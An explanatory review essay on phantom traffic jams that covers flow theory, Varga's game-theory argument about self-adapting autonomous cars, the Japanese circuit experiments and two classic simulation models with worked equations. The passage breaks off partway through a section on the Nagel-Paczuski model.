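# Traffic jams caused by drivers and vehicles that each adapt for themselves: experiments, simulations and what they mean for autonomous cars

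## How drivers who each adapt for themselves can cause a jam

A traffic jam can form without a crash, roadworks or a narrowing of the road, even when every driver is driving normally. Each driver adjusts their speed to the car in front. On a busy enough road, one driver briefly touching the brakes makes the next brake slightly harder, and the one behind harder again, until cars further back come to a stop. Automated cars also set their speed by what their own sensors detect, so it is an open question whether a road full of them would jam in the same way.

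Motorway traffic sometimes crawls for a few minutes and then speeds up again, with no visible cause. Researchers call this a phantom traffic jam. *Traffic and Related Self-Driven Many-Particle Systems*, Helbing's review of the physics of traffic, describes how the engineer Treiterer caught one forming in aerial photographs of a freeway. Despite the name, these jams usually have some small trigger. Helbing cites one that began when a car changed lanes in front of a tightly packed group. But the same kind of disturbance often fades away under comparable conditions.

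### Density, flow and headway

Density is the number of cars per unit length of road, usually per kilometre of lane. Flow is the number of cars that pass a fixed point per unit of time, and it equals density times average speed. If a lane holds 25 cars per kilometre and they all drive at 80 km/h, 2,000 cars pass a fixed point each hour.

Headway is the distance from one car to the next. It is the inverse of density, so 25 cars per kilometre means 40 metres per car. Maerivoet and De Moor (2008), in *Traffic Flow Theory*, split the headway into the car's own length and the gap, which is the distance from its front bumper to the rear bumper of the car ahead. A five-metre car with a 40-metre headway has a gap of 35 metres. Dividing the gap by the speed gives the time gap, which is about 1.6 seconds at 80 km/h. The driver has roughly that long to notice a change ahead and brake.

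Traffic engineers plot flow against density in a graph called the fundamental diagram. At low density the cars hardly affect one another, so flow rises almost in proportion to the number of cars. Beyond a critical density, headways are so short that drivers slow down enough to reduce flow despite the extra cars. Flow reaches zero when the cars stand nearly bumper to bumper, at around 140 cars per kilometre of lane. A flow of 1,000 cars an hour can therefore come from a few cars going fast or a great many going slowly.

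In real measurements, congested traffic gives a wide cloud of points rather than a single curve. Near the peak the data split into two overlapping branches, so over a range of densities traffic may be either free or congested. Free flow in that range is metastable, meaning that it can last for many minutes but a large enough disturbance will turn it into congestion. Helbing reports measurements in which the chance of a breakdown over a long wait was zero below one level of flow, rose steadily above it, and reached 100% at a second, higher level. When congestion clears, traffic settles at a lower flow than it had before the breakdown.

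### Why a jam moves backwards

A stop-and-go wave is a queue that moves upstream, against the direction of driving, as cars join it at the back and pull away from the front.

A worked example in the textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) puts numbers on this. It uses a triangular version of the fundamental diagram,

$$Q(k) = \min\{k,\ 120 - \tfrac{1}{2}k\},$$

where $k$ is density in cars per mile and $Q$ is flow in cars per minute. Free traffic moves at a mile a minute, flow peaks at 80 cars a minute, and cars stand still at 240 per mile. Suppose 48 cars a minute are arriving when something blocks the road. After 30 seconds, 30 cars stand in a queue an eighth of a mile long. The queue has collected more than the 24 cars that half a minute's flow would bring, because its back end has been moving towards the arriving traffic, at a quarter of a mile per minute.

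If the blockage clears at that moment, the same curve has cars leaving the front of the queue at 80 a minute. The front then moves upstream at half a mile per minute, twice as fast as the back, so the queue is gone in another 30 seconds. If 80 cars a minute had been arriving, the front and back would have moved upstream at the same speed, and the jam would have stayed the same length for as long as the traffic kept coming.

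Real jams persist more easily than the triangle implies, because drivers pulling out of a jam leave longer gaps than drivers in dense free traffic. Helbing puts the outflow of a large moving jam at about two thirds of the highest flow that free traffic can reach. *A Review of Stop-and-Go Traffic Wave Suppression Strategies* (He, Laval and colleagues, 2025) gives a smaller loss, up to 25% of the road's capacity. With either figure, cars on a road running close to its maximum join a jam faster than they can leave it. The two remedies it reviews, lowered speed limits on overhead signs and a single car that deliberately hangs back before it meets the wave, therefore both work by reducing the inflow.

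The same review puts the usual speed of these waves at 10 to 20 km/h against the traffic, and shows some in Florida that travelled as far as 50 km. Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable analysis of stop-and-go waves*, measured waves from camera recordings of 6.75 km of Interstate 24 near Nashville on six days in late 2022. They counted any stretch where traffic moved below 15 mph as part of a wave, and found 61 waves in one lane on one day. The edge where cars entered a wave moved back at roughly 12 to 13 mph on average, and the edge where they left it moved slightly slower, so the waves tended to lengthen.

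Ji and colleagues list unstable driving behaviour, fixed bottlenecks, slow vehicles and lane changes as causes of jams. They report a consensus that waves can arise with or without an explicit disturbance, and add that there is still too little field data to sort the causes statistically. This section is about unstable driving, in which the drivers' own adjustments cause the jam.

### Adapting alone, and adapting without regard to others

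The terms used here come from László Varga's position paper *Game Theory Models for the Verification of the Collective Behaviour of Autonomous Cars* (2017). A single automated car that senses its surroundings and plans its way round obstacles performs centralised adaptation, because there is only one actor. When several such cars share the road, adaptation is decentralised, because each car senses its surroundings and chooses its own actions, and no one directs the whole. The adaptation is also non-cooperative if each car follows its own aim, keeps its plans to itself and ignores how its choices affect the others. Cars that radio their intentions to one another and give way accordingly are still decentralised, but they cooperate.

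Varga's argument draws on two ways that drivers adapt. The first is adjusting speed to the car ahead. Drivers do this every second or so, using only the gap and the closing speed, and any error passes backwards from car to car. The second is choosing a route, which drivers do once or a few times per trip, using information that may cover a whole city. This causes jams when many drivers see the same fast road, take it, and slow it down. Better cruise control would do nothing for jams caused by route choice, and a better navigation app would do little for those caused by speed adjustment.

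### Varga's argument

Advocates of autonomous cars expect smoother traffic, less congestion and lower fuel use. Varga points out that these are claims about traffic as a whole, so establishing them requires showing that the cars behave well together, not only that each one drives well by itself.

Varga's first premise is that autonomous cars always follow the preferences their designers gave them, whereas human drivers act partly out of habit, sometimes altruistically wave others through, and sometimes behave as if in a panic. He adds that autonomous cars are better informed, since they can receive data on a car hidden behind a corner or on congestion at the other end of town. He acknowledges that such data may be wrong or malicious but assumes they are good enough. He concludes that unwanted collective behaviour will be a more critical problem with machines than with people. But a car that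 always follows its designed preferences is selfish only if it was designed to be, and a manufacturer or regulator could make it consider other traffic. The argument therefore applies only to cars built solely to serve their own passengers.

Game theory provides a framework for this problem. Cars share limited resources, and the more cars use a road, the worse it serves each of them. The outcome for each car depends on the choices of all the others, which it may not know. In an equilibrium, no car can do better by changing only its own action. The optimum is the state with the greatest total benefit to the cars. An equilibrium can fall short of the optimum, and some situations have several equilibria and no way for the cars to know which one to aim for. Varga gives the example of two autonomous cars that meet from opposite ends of a street so narrowed by parked cars that only one vehicle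 can get through at a time. They block each other if both are programmed to go first, and they wait forever if both are programmed to wait. The standard solution in game theory is for each car to choose at random with some probability, but Varga rules this out as a way to control cars in such a spot.

Varga devotes one sentence to evidence from real driving, referring to a video in which a small disturbance grows into serious jams when the drivers apply non-cooperative decentralised adaptation. The video shows people driving around a circular track in Japan. (Varga's reference names a 2009 paper on the circuit experiments, but the printed link leads to the data of a 2008 one.) One objection is that a single automated car calmed the waves on a similar ring in an American experiment. Varga answers that this car forced its speed on the others and so "plays the role of a kind of central controller".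 That reading is open to dispute, because the car gave no orders and could only drive in front of people, as any driver does.

The proofs are about how drivers choose routes. Earlier work had shown that drivers who choose routes repeatedly and learn from past trips settle into an equilibrium. Varga objects that autonomous cars will instead choose routes one by one, using live data, as they enter the network. In his model of that situation, equilibrium is not guaranteed, traffic may fluctuate, and drivers can be worse off with live information than without it.

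From this Varga concludes that cars adapting to real-time data without cooperating are not guaranteed to reach the optimum, or even a mediocre but steady equilibrium, and that some form of cooperation is needed. A central authority could assign every car its route, much as airports direct aircraft on the ground, but passengers might refuse a detour for the common good, and the authority would be a bottleneck and a single point of failure. Varga prefers a service that collects the cars' intended routes, forecasts the traffic and sends the forecast to cars that are still choosing. Even this gives no general guarantee, since cars that decide at the same moment cannot take account of one another. He conjectures that it would work if simultaneous decisions were prevented, but he has proved this only for a small network with a single stream of traffic. If nobody can verify a cooperative scheme,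 he writes, central control is the only option left.

The conclusion is only that good behaviour is not guaranteed, and one bad network is enough to show this. It does not establish how often real roads resemble that network, or how large the loss is when they do. The concern extends beyond traffic. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists destabilising dynamics, the runaway effects that can arise when adaptive AI agents react to one another, among its seven risk factors.

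### Two gaps in the argument

The circuit experiment used human drivers, but the conclusion is about machines. Varga's first premise is that the two differ, so he needs some reason to think that machines would jam too. Recent evidence complicates the comparison. In *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* (2026), Zhou, Jin and colleagues examined 25 human-driven cars following one another in Hefei, China, and found that the drivers absorbed small fluctuations in speed, so no wave formed. They then simulated a line of cars under a model of commercial adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set gap to the car ahead, and similar small variations grew into six distinct bands of slow traffic. They attribute the difference to spacing. Above a certain speed, the human drivers left disproportionately more room, which let them absorb a slowdown, while the cruise-control systems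 kept a nearly constant time gap.

If that holds up, it would support Varga's worry about machines, though for a reason he does not give. It would also make the human experiment he relies on a poor guide even to human driving, since people made waves on a ring but damped them in a line. The comparison is weakened by its use of a real human platoon and a simulated automated one. The automated platoon was simulated because there is no large dataset on lines of cars using cruise control in everyday traffic.

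The other gap concerns the cause. Varga attributes the circuit jam to non-cooperative adaptation, which suggests that drivers pursuing their own ends are at fault. But drivers on a single-lane ring have little to gain from selfishness, because they can't overtake or choose a route, and all of them would be better off at a steady speed. Their problem is that they see mostly the car ahead and react a moment late. Cooperative drivers with the same reflexes might jam just as badly. If so, the remedy would be quicker reactions, longer gaps or data from further up the road, and changing the cars' objectives would achieve little. Route choice is different, because a driver with perfect information can still add to congestion by taking the road that is quickest for that driver but slows traffic overall. A remedy there has to address drivers' aims as well as their information.

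## The Japanese circuit experiments

The video that Varga cites comes from a 2001 experiment in which a group of Japanese physicists put real cars on a circular track to test their computer models. In the models, cars on a ring road jammed without any obstacle if there were enough of them. In an early account of the runs, *渋滞形成のサーキット実験*, Fukui, Ichikawa and colleagues (2003) recall that some critics found a ring too idealised to settle anything about real roads, and others still held that jams form only at bottlenecks. In 2009 the group repeated the experiment on a larger indoor track with up to 40 cars.

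### Twenty-two cars on a 230-metre circle

In *Traffic jams without bottlenecks*, Sugiyama, Fukui and colleagues (2008) ran their experiment on flat ground at a Japanese automotive college, with its students as drivers. The track was a uniform single-lane circuit, 230 metres long. A 360-degree camera stood in the middle, and the group later read each car's position off the video by hand.

Sugiyama and colleagues chose the number of cars with the help of the optimal velocity model, in which each car adjusts towards a speed that suits its headway. With 22 cars on the 230-metre circuit, the average headway was about 10.5 metres. If the cars were four metres long, the time gap at 30 km/h was about 0.8 seconds, half that in the earlier example of 40-metre headways at 80 km/h. They concede that this speed seems high for the spacing, but explain that they needed it to make even flow unstable, the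 condition in which their theory predicted a jam.

The drivers first spread out almost evenly at about 30 km/h. After that, their only instructions were to follow the car ahead safely and to try to maintain their cruising speed.

At first the cars went round evenly. Then the headways began to vary slightly, and the variations grew until several cars had to stop briefly. A picture taken three minutes after the start shows five cars bunched in a jam. The jam stayed the same size as it moved backwards round the circle at roughly 20 km/h. Cars outside it travelled at about 40 km/h, faster than the drivers had set out to go. The jam's backward speed matches that of the wave in Treiterer's aerial photographs, and Sugiyama and colleagues take this as evidence that the five-car jam was the same phenomenon as a motorway jam.

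A second run with 23 cars also jammed, and the wave moved at the same speed. With 20 cars there was no jam, according to *Detailed Data of Traffic Jam Experiment* (Nakayama, Fukui and colleagues, 2007). Accounts differ on how long the jam took to form. The 2008 paper gives three minutes, but that figure should not carry much weight, because Fukui and colleagues give five minutes and a later paper gives about ten.

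No one could identify a single event that set off the jam. Sugiyama and colleagues attribute it to density. They say that small fluctuations are always present and fade away when there are few cars, but above a critical density they grow until the smooth flow breaks down. On this view, a bottleneck on a real road triggers jams by raising the density upstream, but is not their origin. Many traffic engineers disagree that bottlenecks are only triggers. If density is the cause, the remedy is to limit the number of cars. *An accident?* (2008), a press release from the Institute of Physics, suggests that toll roads might admit only as many cars as they can carry without jamming.

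### The fast, even flow before the jam

In *Metastability in the formation of an experimental traffic jam*, Nakayama, Fukui and colleagues (2009) found that the cars drove faster and more evenly just before the jam formed than they had at the start.

In the run with 22 cars, described in their 2007 report, speeds varied a good deal at first, and dense patches kept forming and dissolving. Then the variation shrank, the average speed rose, and for some time all the cars circulated quickly and smoothly. A small dense patch that appeared during this period grew into the jam. The record of the whole sequence covers 250 seconds, so the smooth flow can have lasted only a few minutes. The group also compared a fast, a typical and a slow driver. They drove rather differently at the beginning and end, but during the smooth flow they held almost the same speed, each at a different headway.

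Nakayama and colleagues tentatively suggest why a jam might need smooth traffic to start. When traffic is uneven, the sparse stretches between dense patches hinder a patch that is starting to grow, so a jam may need an unbroken dense stretch of a certain length. That would fit their simulations, in which very short jams soon vanish. This is a conjecture from one clear case, because in the 23-car run the speeds fluctuated more and the change to a jam was much harder to see.

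Nakayama and colleagues call the calm period metastable, which means that only a large enough disturbance should have ended it. Sugiyama and colleagues described unstable flow in 2008, in which even the tiniest disturbance grows. The two are hard to tell apart for a few minutes, because a tiny disturbance needs time to become visible. Telling them apart would require disturbing the same smooth flow by different amounts and seeing which disturbances died out. Nobody did that in 2001, so the run is evidence that dense smooth flow can last for minutes and then fail, but it does not show whether a disturbance had to reach a certain size to end it.

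The top speeds also differed between the two runs. Nakayama and colleagues think the drivers may have adapted to the situation or improved with practice. Such changes are a nuisance in a physics experiment, but they are part of what this report examines.

### Ten to forty cars in a baseball stadium

Two runs with a jam and one without are not enough to locate a critical density. To find it, Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues moved indoors to the Nagoya Dome in December 2009, and reported the experiment in *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit* (2013). They removed the pitcher's mound and the artificial turf, and covered the places where the bases had been with grey sheets so that the surroundings would look the same all the way round. The track was 314 metres long, and a laser scanner in the middle recorded the cars' positions to within 16 centimetres.

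Fifty-two college students took turns driving identical small Toyotas in 19 sessions over two days. Each session lasted 6 to 21 minutes and involved 10 to 40 cars. The cars joined the track one by one behind a leader who drove slowly until everyone was on. The drivers then had instructions to drive safely, in their own manner, with a target speed of 30 km/h.

Tadaki and colleagues looked for two signs of a jam. One was a wide spread of speeds, since cars crawl inside a jam and run freely outside it. The other was a wide scatter in the plot of flow against density, for which they took measurements at three points on the circle over 45-second intervals. The second day went like this:

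| Cars | Sessions | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | Smooth throughout |
| 28 | 2 | One nearly smooth; in the other an early jam dissolved and a new one formed near the end |
| 30 | 2 | One clear stop-and-go wave; one mixture of jams and smooth flow |
| 32 | 2 | Jammed, with widely scattered flow |
| 34 | 3 | One clear stop-and-go wave; two with jams that came and went |

Flow stayed smooth with up to 25 cars, but with 28 or more, the cars' speeds varied more. Tadaki and colleagues therefore put the critical density between 80 and 90 cars per kilometre. With 28 and 30 cars, they found both smooth and jammed flow at the same density, which they interpreted as metastability. This is better evidence than the calm spell of 2001, because the same number of cars on the same road produced both kinds of flow.

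On a Japanese expressway the critical density is about 25 cars per kilometre, less than a third of the critical density in the dome. Tadaki and colleagues attribute the difference to speed. Free traffic averaged 120 km/h on the expressway and about 40 km/h in the dome, and a car going three times as fast needs three times the headway. Dividing the dome's figure by three gives 27 to 30 cars per kilometre, which is close to 25.

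The match depends on tripling the whole headway, including the length of the car, which does not grow with speed. Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues (2015) present this rule as a supposition in *Critical Density of Experimental Traffic Jam*. If only the gap between cars grows in proportion to speed, the dome's result translates to roughly 33 to 39 cars per kilometre, and the agreement is much worse. In their first report on the dome, *Experiment of traffic jam in Nagoya Dome*, Sugiyama, Kikuchi and colleagues (2010) warned that comparing the track directly with an expressway was meaningless without a proper rescaling, because the top speeds and the way speed depends on headway are different. The threefold rule is a crude first attempt at that rescaling. It makes it plausible that the same mechanism operates on both roads, but it could not be used to predict when a particular motorway will jam.

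### Results that fit less well

The table leaves out the first day. After warm-up runs with 10 and 12 cars, the group ran sessions with 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40 cars. The average speed fell as the track filled up, as expected, but the spread of speeds did not rise. Tadaki and colleagues attributed this to drivers who were extremely cautious and did not seem to be driving at the speed they wanted. They kept the warm-up runs and dropped the other five sessions from their main analysis.

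It is a reasonable choice if the aim is to measure a property of traffic at normal driving, but the five sessions turned out to be interesting in their own right. *Characterizing and distinguishing free and jammed traffic flows* (Tadaki, 2016) reanalysed them using the correlation of speeds, which captures how far a car that is slower than average tends to have slow cars around it. The correlation disappears within one or two cars in smooth flow but reaches much further in a jam. Four of the five sessions from the first day had the wide spread and long correlation of jammed traffic, including the ones with only 20 and 25 cars, and the 25-car session showed signs of two jams at once. On the second day, 25 cars had run smoothly. The track and the cars were the same, but people drove differently. The critical density in the dome therefore depended partly on the drivers, and cautious drivers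 seem to have jammed at lower densities as well as making traffic safer and slower.

The two sessions with the clearest stop-and-go waves, which had 30 and 34 cars, needed a separate graph. A fixed measuring point counts only cars that pass it, so it misses cars while they are stopped. Most of the data therefore came from cars moving freely between jams, and the two worst jams looked much like light traffic on the graph. Tadaki and colleagues do not regard these sessions as a different kind of traffic, since the cars' tracks look the same as in other jams. Detectors buried in expressways count cars in the same way, and data from real roads have produced similarly misleading graphs.

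Three sessions had 34 cars, with different drivers each time. Traffic was unstable in all three, but in one the cars stopped completely, and in the other two they kept crawling while jams came and went. Sugiyama and colleagues note in the 2010 report that even the same driver may produce a different result depending on how they drive that time. Tadaki later found a pattern in some of this variation. The faster the cars went outside a jam, the slower they went inside it, because a fast car takes longer to slow down and gets closer to the car in front. In a simulation, giving the cars slightly different top speeds was enough to turn a jam of stopped cars into one of crawling cars.

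Some jams also dissolved on their own. Several sessions on the second day began with a jam, quite possibly because the cars had joined the track in a slow procession. In one session with 34 cars, the initial jam began to dissolve after about 220 seconds. Traffic was then almost smooth, with some faint jams, until a distinct new jam emerged at around 550 seconds.

In the session with 40 cars, the headway was under eight metres, everybody drove slowly, and the flow was even. Some models predict that very dense traffic becomes stable again in this way. But the session took place on the first day, when drivers were cautious, and Tadaki and colleagues say it is not clear whether they saw the stable flow that the models predict. They found that the speeds were uncorrelated, as in free flow, but more widely spread. According to the 2010 report, 40 cars was close to the limit at which driving was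 possible at all. Perhaps people with four metres in front of them have little room to drive unevenly.

### What a ring takes away and what it adds

A ring has no merges, exits or other lanes, no first car with open road ahead, and no last car. This makes it an excellent design for testing the claim that jams need no obstacle, because it removes the usual suspected causes. It also removes most of what real drivers adapt to, so the experiments cannot show how many everyday jams start this way.

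The ring adds two things. The first is that a disturbance returns to the driver who started it and goes round again, whereas on a straight road it passes each driver once and leaves by the end of the line. Suppose, for illustration, that each driver enlarges a disturbance by 2%. After one pass along 22 cars it is about one and a half times its original size, which nobody would notice. The disturbance moves backwards at about 20 km/h while the cars come towards it at about 30 km/h, so it passes all 22 of them roughly every 17 seconds. After ten passes, a little under three minutes, it is nearly 80 times its original size. A straight road would need a line of 220 cars to do the same. Szaksz, Molnar and colleagues (2025) likewise note that congestion takes a relatively large number of vehicles to form in an open line, which makes it hard to study by experiment.

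Fukui and colleagues were aware of this in 2003. They wrote that fluctuations on a ring grow by going round it, whereas on a real road a bottleneck helps them grow. I think that is a fair but limited defence of the design.

A disturbance grows as it goes round the circuit only if the drivers amplify it. If each driver reduced it by 2%, it would die out over repeated laps.

The ring also keeps the density fixed. A driver on an open road who dislikes being close to the car ahead can drop back, and the traffic thins out a little. On a ring, any extra room in front of one car comes out of the room in front of the others. This may be why drivers made waves on the ring but absorbed them in the open line that Zhou and colleagues studied in Hefei.

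The number of runs is small. According to the 2010 report, the outdoor experiment of 2001 consisted of a few trials, including practice, and only two of them produced the jams analysed in the published papers. The dome had 19 sessions, but its critical density rests largely on three of them: the smooth one with 25 cars and the two with 28. One of the 28-car sessions looked smooth in the plot of the cars' tracks, and the 2010 report describes 28 cars as showing some instability without a clear jam, which would put the threshold closer to 30 cars. The main analysis uses no session with more than 12 but fewer than 25 cars. The drivers in the dome were all students, and they gained practice from run to run. The basic finding still holds, because one good jam is enough to support it, but the critical density of 0.08 to 0.09 is much less certain than it looks.

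### Were these drivers selfish?

Varga attributes the ring jam to non-cooperative decentralised adaptation. The adaptation was decentralised, and it was non-cooperative in the sense that the drivers shared no plans and were not told to consider the cars behind them.

Beyond that, the label fits poorly. The experimenters had given every driver the same aim, so it was not really the drivers' own. A driver who closed up on the car in front to get back to 30 km/h was doing as asked. The jam is better described as 22 people failing to do together what they were all trying to do.

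The drivers' instructions may matter more than their motives. In both experiments the drivers had a target speed, so after slowing down they had a reason to speed up again, and on a crowded circuit that meant closing in on the next slow car. Equally selfish drivers might have produced different traffic if they had been told to keep a steady gap or avoid braking.

One driver in the 23-car run in effect followed a different rule by driving slowly. According to Nakayama and colleagues, this single slow car dissolved the jam, although another soon formed. The driver may just have been slow, without thinking of the others. American researchers later put an automated car on a similar ring to do the same thing deliberately.

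## Simulated drivers: two models in which jams form

The Japanese physicists who ran the circuit experiments were testing a model that some of them had helped to write. Unlike the students on the track, simulated drivers follow a known rule exactly, so a researcher can remove one part of the rule and see whether the jams go away. Phantom jams form for different reasons in two models from the 1990s. In the optimal velocity model, they grow because drivers adjust too slowly to changes in the distance to the car ahead. In the Nagel-Schreckenberg model, they grow because drivers sometimes brake harder than they need to.

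### The optimal velocity model

Masako Bando, Katsuya Hasebe and three colleagues, Sugiyama among them, proposed the model in 1995. Each driver looks at the headway $h$ and has in mind a speed $V(h)$ that suits it. This speed is zero when the cars almost touch, rises as the headway grows, and levels off at the speed the driver would choose on an empty road. A driver whose actual speed $v$ differs from $V(h)$ accelerates or brakes in proportion to the difference:

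$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a\,[V(h) - v].$$

The constant $a$, called the sensitivity, measures how quickly the driver responds. Its inverse is the time the driver takes to remove nearly two thirds of any difference, which is half a second when $a = 2$ per second.

When $N$ cars on a ring of length $L$ all have the same headway $b = L/N$ and drive at $V(b)$, no car speeds up or slows down, so they could circulate this way forever. Whether they would in practice depends on whether small errors grow or die out. The derivation below follows *Analysis of Optimal Velocity Model with Explicit Delay* (Bando, Hasebe and colleagues, 1998), with the extra reaction delay set to zero.

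Shift each car slightly from its proper place, and call the shift of car $n$ $y_n$, where car $n+1$ is the one ahead. For small shifts, the desired speed changes by the slope $f = V'(b)$ times the change in headway, so

$$\ddot{y}_n = a\,[f\,(y_{n+1} - y_n) - \dot{y}_n].$$

Any pattern of small shifts is a sum of ripples, each with a whole number of cycles round the ring. In a ripple with $k$ cycles, neighbouring cars are out of step by an angle $\alpha = 2\pi k/N$. Writing the ripple as $y_n = e^{i\alpha n + zt}$ turns the equation into

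$$z^2 + az = af\,(e^{i\alpha} - 1).$$

The real part of $z$ is the rate at which the ripple grows or shrinks. On the border between the two, the real part is zero and $z = i\omega$. Separating the real and imaginary parts then gives

$$\omega^2 = af\,(1 - \cos\alpha), \qquad \omega = f \sin\alpha.$$

Squaring the second equation and putting it into the first leaves $f(1 + \cos\alpha) = a$. So a ripple keeps its size when the slope $f$ equals $a/(1+\cos\alpha)$, dies out when the slope is smaller and grows when it is larger. The limit is lowest for the longest ripples, for which $\alpha$ is close to zero and $\cos\alpha$ close to one. Every ripple therefore dies out if

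$$V'(b) < \frac{a}{2}.$$

On a finite ring, even the longest ripple has an angle a little above zero, so the exact limit is slightly higher, at $0.51a$ for 22 cars.

Bando and colleagues show that when a leading car changes speed gently, its follower repeats the change $1/f$ seconds later. The condition means that traffic flows evenly if the driver's response time, $1/a$, is less than half that delay.

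Suppose the car ahead slows a little under a steep rule, so that a small loss of headway calls for a large loss of speed. The follower slows gradually, and the headway keeps shrinking in the meantime. By the time the follower has matched the leader's new speed, the cars are closer than that speed allows. The follower then has to drive slower than the leader for a while to regain the distance, so the next driver sees a larger drop in speed than the first one did. The same delay matters when traffic picks up, because the gap grows too long and the driver then speeds up too much. With a flat rule or a quick response, speed follows headway closely enough that these errors don't build up. *On the Controversy around Daganzo's Requiem for and Aw-Rascle's Resurrection* (2008) points out that the initial variation can be infinitesimally small, which is why the resulting jams seem to have no origin.

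The slow response in this model comes from drivers adjusting gradually, not from slow reflexes. Bando and colleagues put the physical and mechanical reaction time at around 0.1 seconds, while real cars repeat the movements of the car ahead about a second late. The model produces this one-second lag with no reaction time. When they added a reaction delay of up to 0.2 seconds, the jams changed only as they would have with slightly lower sensitivity. But in their motorway version of the model, a driver with a delay above 0.44 seconds could not settle into steady driving even behind a leader at constant speed.

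### A worked example, and a motorway

A standard illustration uses the S-shaped function

$$V(h) = \tanh(h - 2) + \tanh 2$$

with $a = 1$, in arbitrary units of distance and time. The speed is zero at zero headway and levels off at about 1.96. The slope is $1/\cosh^2(h-2)$, which peaks at 1 when $h = 2$ and falls away on both sides. It exceeds $a/2 = 0.5$ for headways between about 1.12 and 2.88, and there even flow is unstable.

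A hundred cars on a ring of length 200 have a headway of 2, where the slope is twice the limit, so ripples longer than four cars grow and shorter ones die out. The fastest-growing ripple is about seven and a half cars long and doubles in size every nine units of time. At that rate, a ripple that displaces cars by a thousandth of a unit grows to a full unit in about 90 units of time. Jams form only in a middle range of headways. With 40 cars on the same ring, the headway is 5 and the flow is stable because drivers hardly respond to changes in headway. With 200 cars, the headway is 1 and the flow is stable again, at about a tenth of the top speed.

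The ripple calculation is valid only for small ripples, so larger ones have to be simulated. Bando and colleagues found that the cars end up in alternating dense and sparse stretches that move backwards round the ring at a constant speed. The headway and speed inside each kind of stretch depend only on $a$ and $V$, so adding cars does not change them. A driver entering a dense stretch is faster than the headway warrants, and a driver leaving one is slower, so each car repeatedly traces the same loop on a graph of speed against headway.

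They also fitted the model to Japanese motorway data, which gave $a = 2$ per second and

$$V(h) = 16.8\,[\tanh 0.086\,(h - 25) + 0.913]$$

in metres and seconds. The steepest slope is 1.44 per second, above the limit of 1, and flow is unstable for headways between about 18 and 32 metres. That corresponds to 31 to 56 cars per kilometre, and to speeds of about 22 to 89 km/h. The lower end is not far from the critical density of 25 cars per kilometre that Tadaki and colleagues cite for a Japanese expressway. Since the model's constants came from such roads in the first place, the agreement is a check on consistency and little more.

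The numbers do show how near to stability these drivers are. Raising $a$ from 2 to 2.9 per second, which cuts the response time from half a second to about a third, would make flow stable at every headway. Drivers could also use one more piece of information. The optimal velocity model ignores the speed of the car ahead. If a driver also brakes or accelerates in proportion to the difference in speed, with a strength $c$, the stability conditions that Korbmacher, Khound and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-induced stop-and-go traffic dynamics*, review reduce to

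$$V'(b) \le \frac{a}{2} + c.$$

For the motorway drivers, a $c$ of 0.45 per second would be enough. This means each driver brakes an extra 0.45 metres per second squared for each metre per second at which the gap is closing.

### The Nagel-Schreckenberg model

Nagel and Schreckenberg (1992), in *A cellular automaton model for freeway traffic*, used a cruder model. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change at once, in discrete steps, by a fixed rule. Here the road is a row of cells, each either empty or holding one car, and each car has a whole-number speed between zero and a maximum. *The Nagel-Schreckenberg model revisited* (Schadschneider, 1999) gives the usual scale: a cell is 7.5 metres long, the length of road that one car takes up in the densest jam, and a step lasts about a second. With the usual maximum of 5 cells per step, the fastest cars drive at about 135 km/h.

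At each step, every car goes through four rules in order:

1. If the car is below the maximum speed, its speed goes up by one.
2. If its speed is now greater than the number of empty cells ahead, the speed drops to that number.
3. With probability $p$, a moving car loses one more unit of speed.
4. The car moves forward by as many cells as its speed.

Rule 1 makes drivers go as fast as the road allows, and rule 2 prevents crashes. Rule 3 accounts for drivers' lapses: they let their speed wander on an open road, start late when the car ahead moves off, and brake more than they need to.

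A small ring can show what rule 3 does. It has 12 cells, a maximum speed of 2, and four cars with two empty cells in front of each. Car B follows A, C follows B, D follows C, and A follows D. All four drive at speed 2, and without random slowing they would do so forever. The table gives the cars' speeds when A slows at random once, and when B also slows at random one step later.

| Step | A slows once | A slows, then B overreacts |
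|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 2, 2 |
| 2 | 2, 1, 2, 2 | 2, 0, 2, 2 |
| 3 | 2, 2, 1, 2 | 2, 1, 0, 2 |
| 4 | 2, 2, 2, 1 | 2, 2, 1, 0 |
| 5 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 2, 1 |
| 6 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 2, 2 |
| 7 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |

In the middle column, A's lapse leaves B with only one empty cell ahead, so B drops to speed 1 under rule 2. C then has to do the same, followed by D. The slowdown passes back one car per step without growing. When it has gone all the way round, it meets the extra space that A's lapse opened in front of A, and it vanishes.

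In the right-hand column, B also needs to drop only to speed 1, but rule 3 lowers its speed by one more unit and B stops. C then arrives directly behind a standing car and has to stop too, as does D. The smallest possible lapse, followed by one overreaction, has stopped three cars. This jam clears because no driver makes another mistake. With rule 3 active throughout, cars in the queue will also be late in pulling away, new arrivals will overreact, and the queue can last.

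With $p = 0$, Schadschneider finds no spontaneous jams. Every car reaches full speed at densities up to one car per $v_{max} + 1$ cells, where $v_{max}$ is the maximum speed. For a maximum of 5, that is one car per six cells, or about 22 per kilometre. At higher densities the cars must go slower on average, but they do not tend to bunch, and the pattern they settle into on the ring depends on how they started out.

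Randomness alone is not enough to produce jams either. According to *Statistical Physics of Vehicular Traffic and Some Related Systems*, a review of such models, swapping rules 2 and 3 removes the jams even though the cars still slow down at random. In the small ring, if B's random slowdown came first, B would drop from 2 to 1 and would not need to brake further for the one empty cell ahead. Jams form in this model because the random slowdown comes on top of the braking a car already has to do.

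It is unclear how much these models tell us about real roads, because a modeller can choose whether jams appear. *Probabilistic Traffic Flow Breakdown In Stochastic Car Following Models*, by Jost and Nagel, showed that changing a single parameter can determine whether jams form spontaneously in a model with random driver behaviour. Jost and Nagel noted that researchers still disagreed about whether real traffic breaks down spontaneously. A model that produces jams shows that a mechanism could cause them, but only measurements of real drivers can show whether it does.

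### Jams of all sizes from one stopped car

In the original model, new jams keep starting everywhere, and their effects overlap. To see what a single disturbance does, Nagel and Paczuski (1995), in *Emergent Traffic Jams*, changed the rules so that a car at full speed with a clear road keeps exactly the same speed. They called this the cruise control limit. Only cars caught in a jam behave randomly. Each has an even chance of failing to accelerate when it could, and an even chance of braking one unit too hard.

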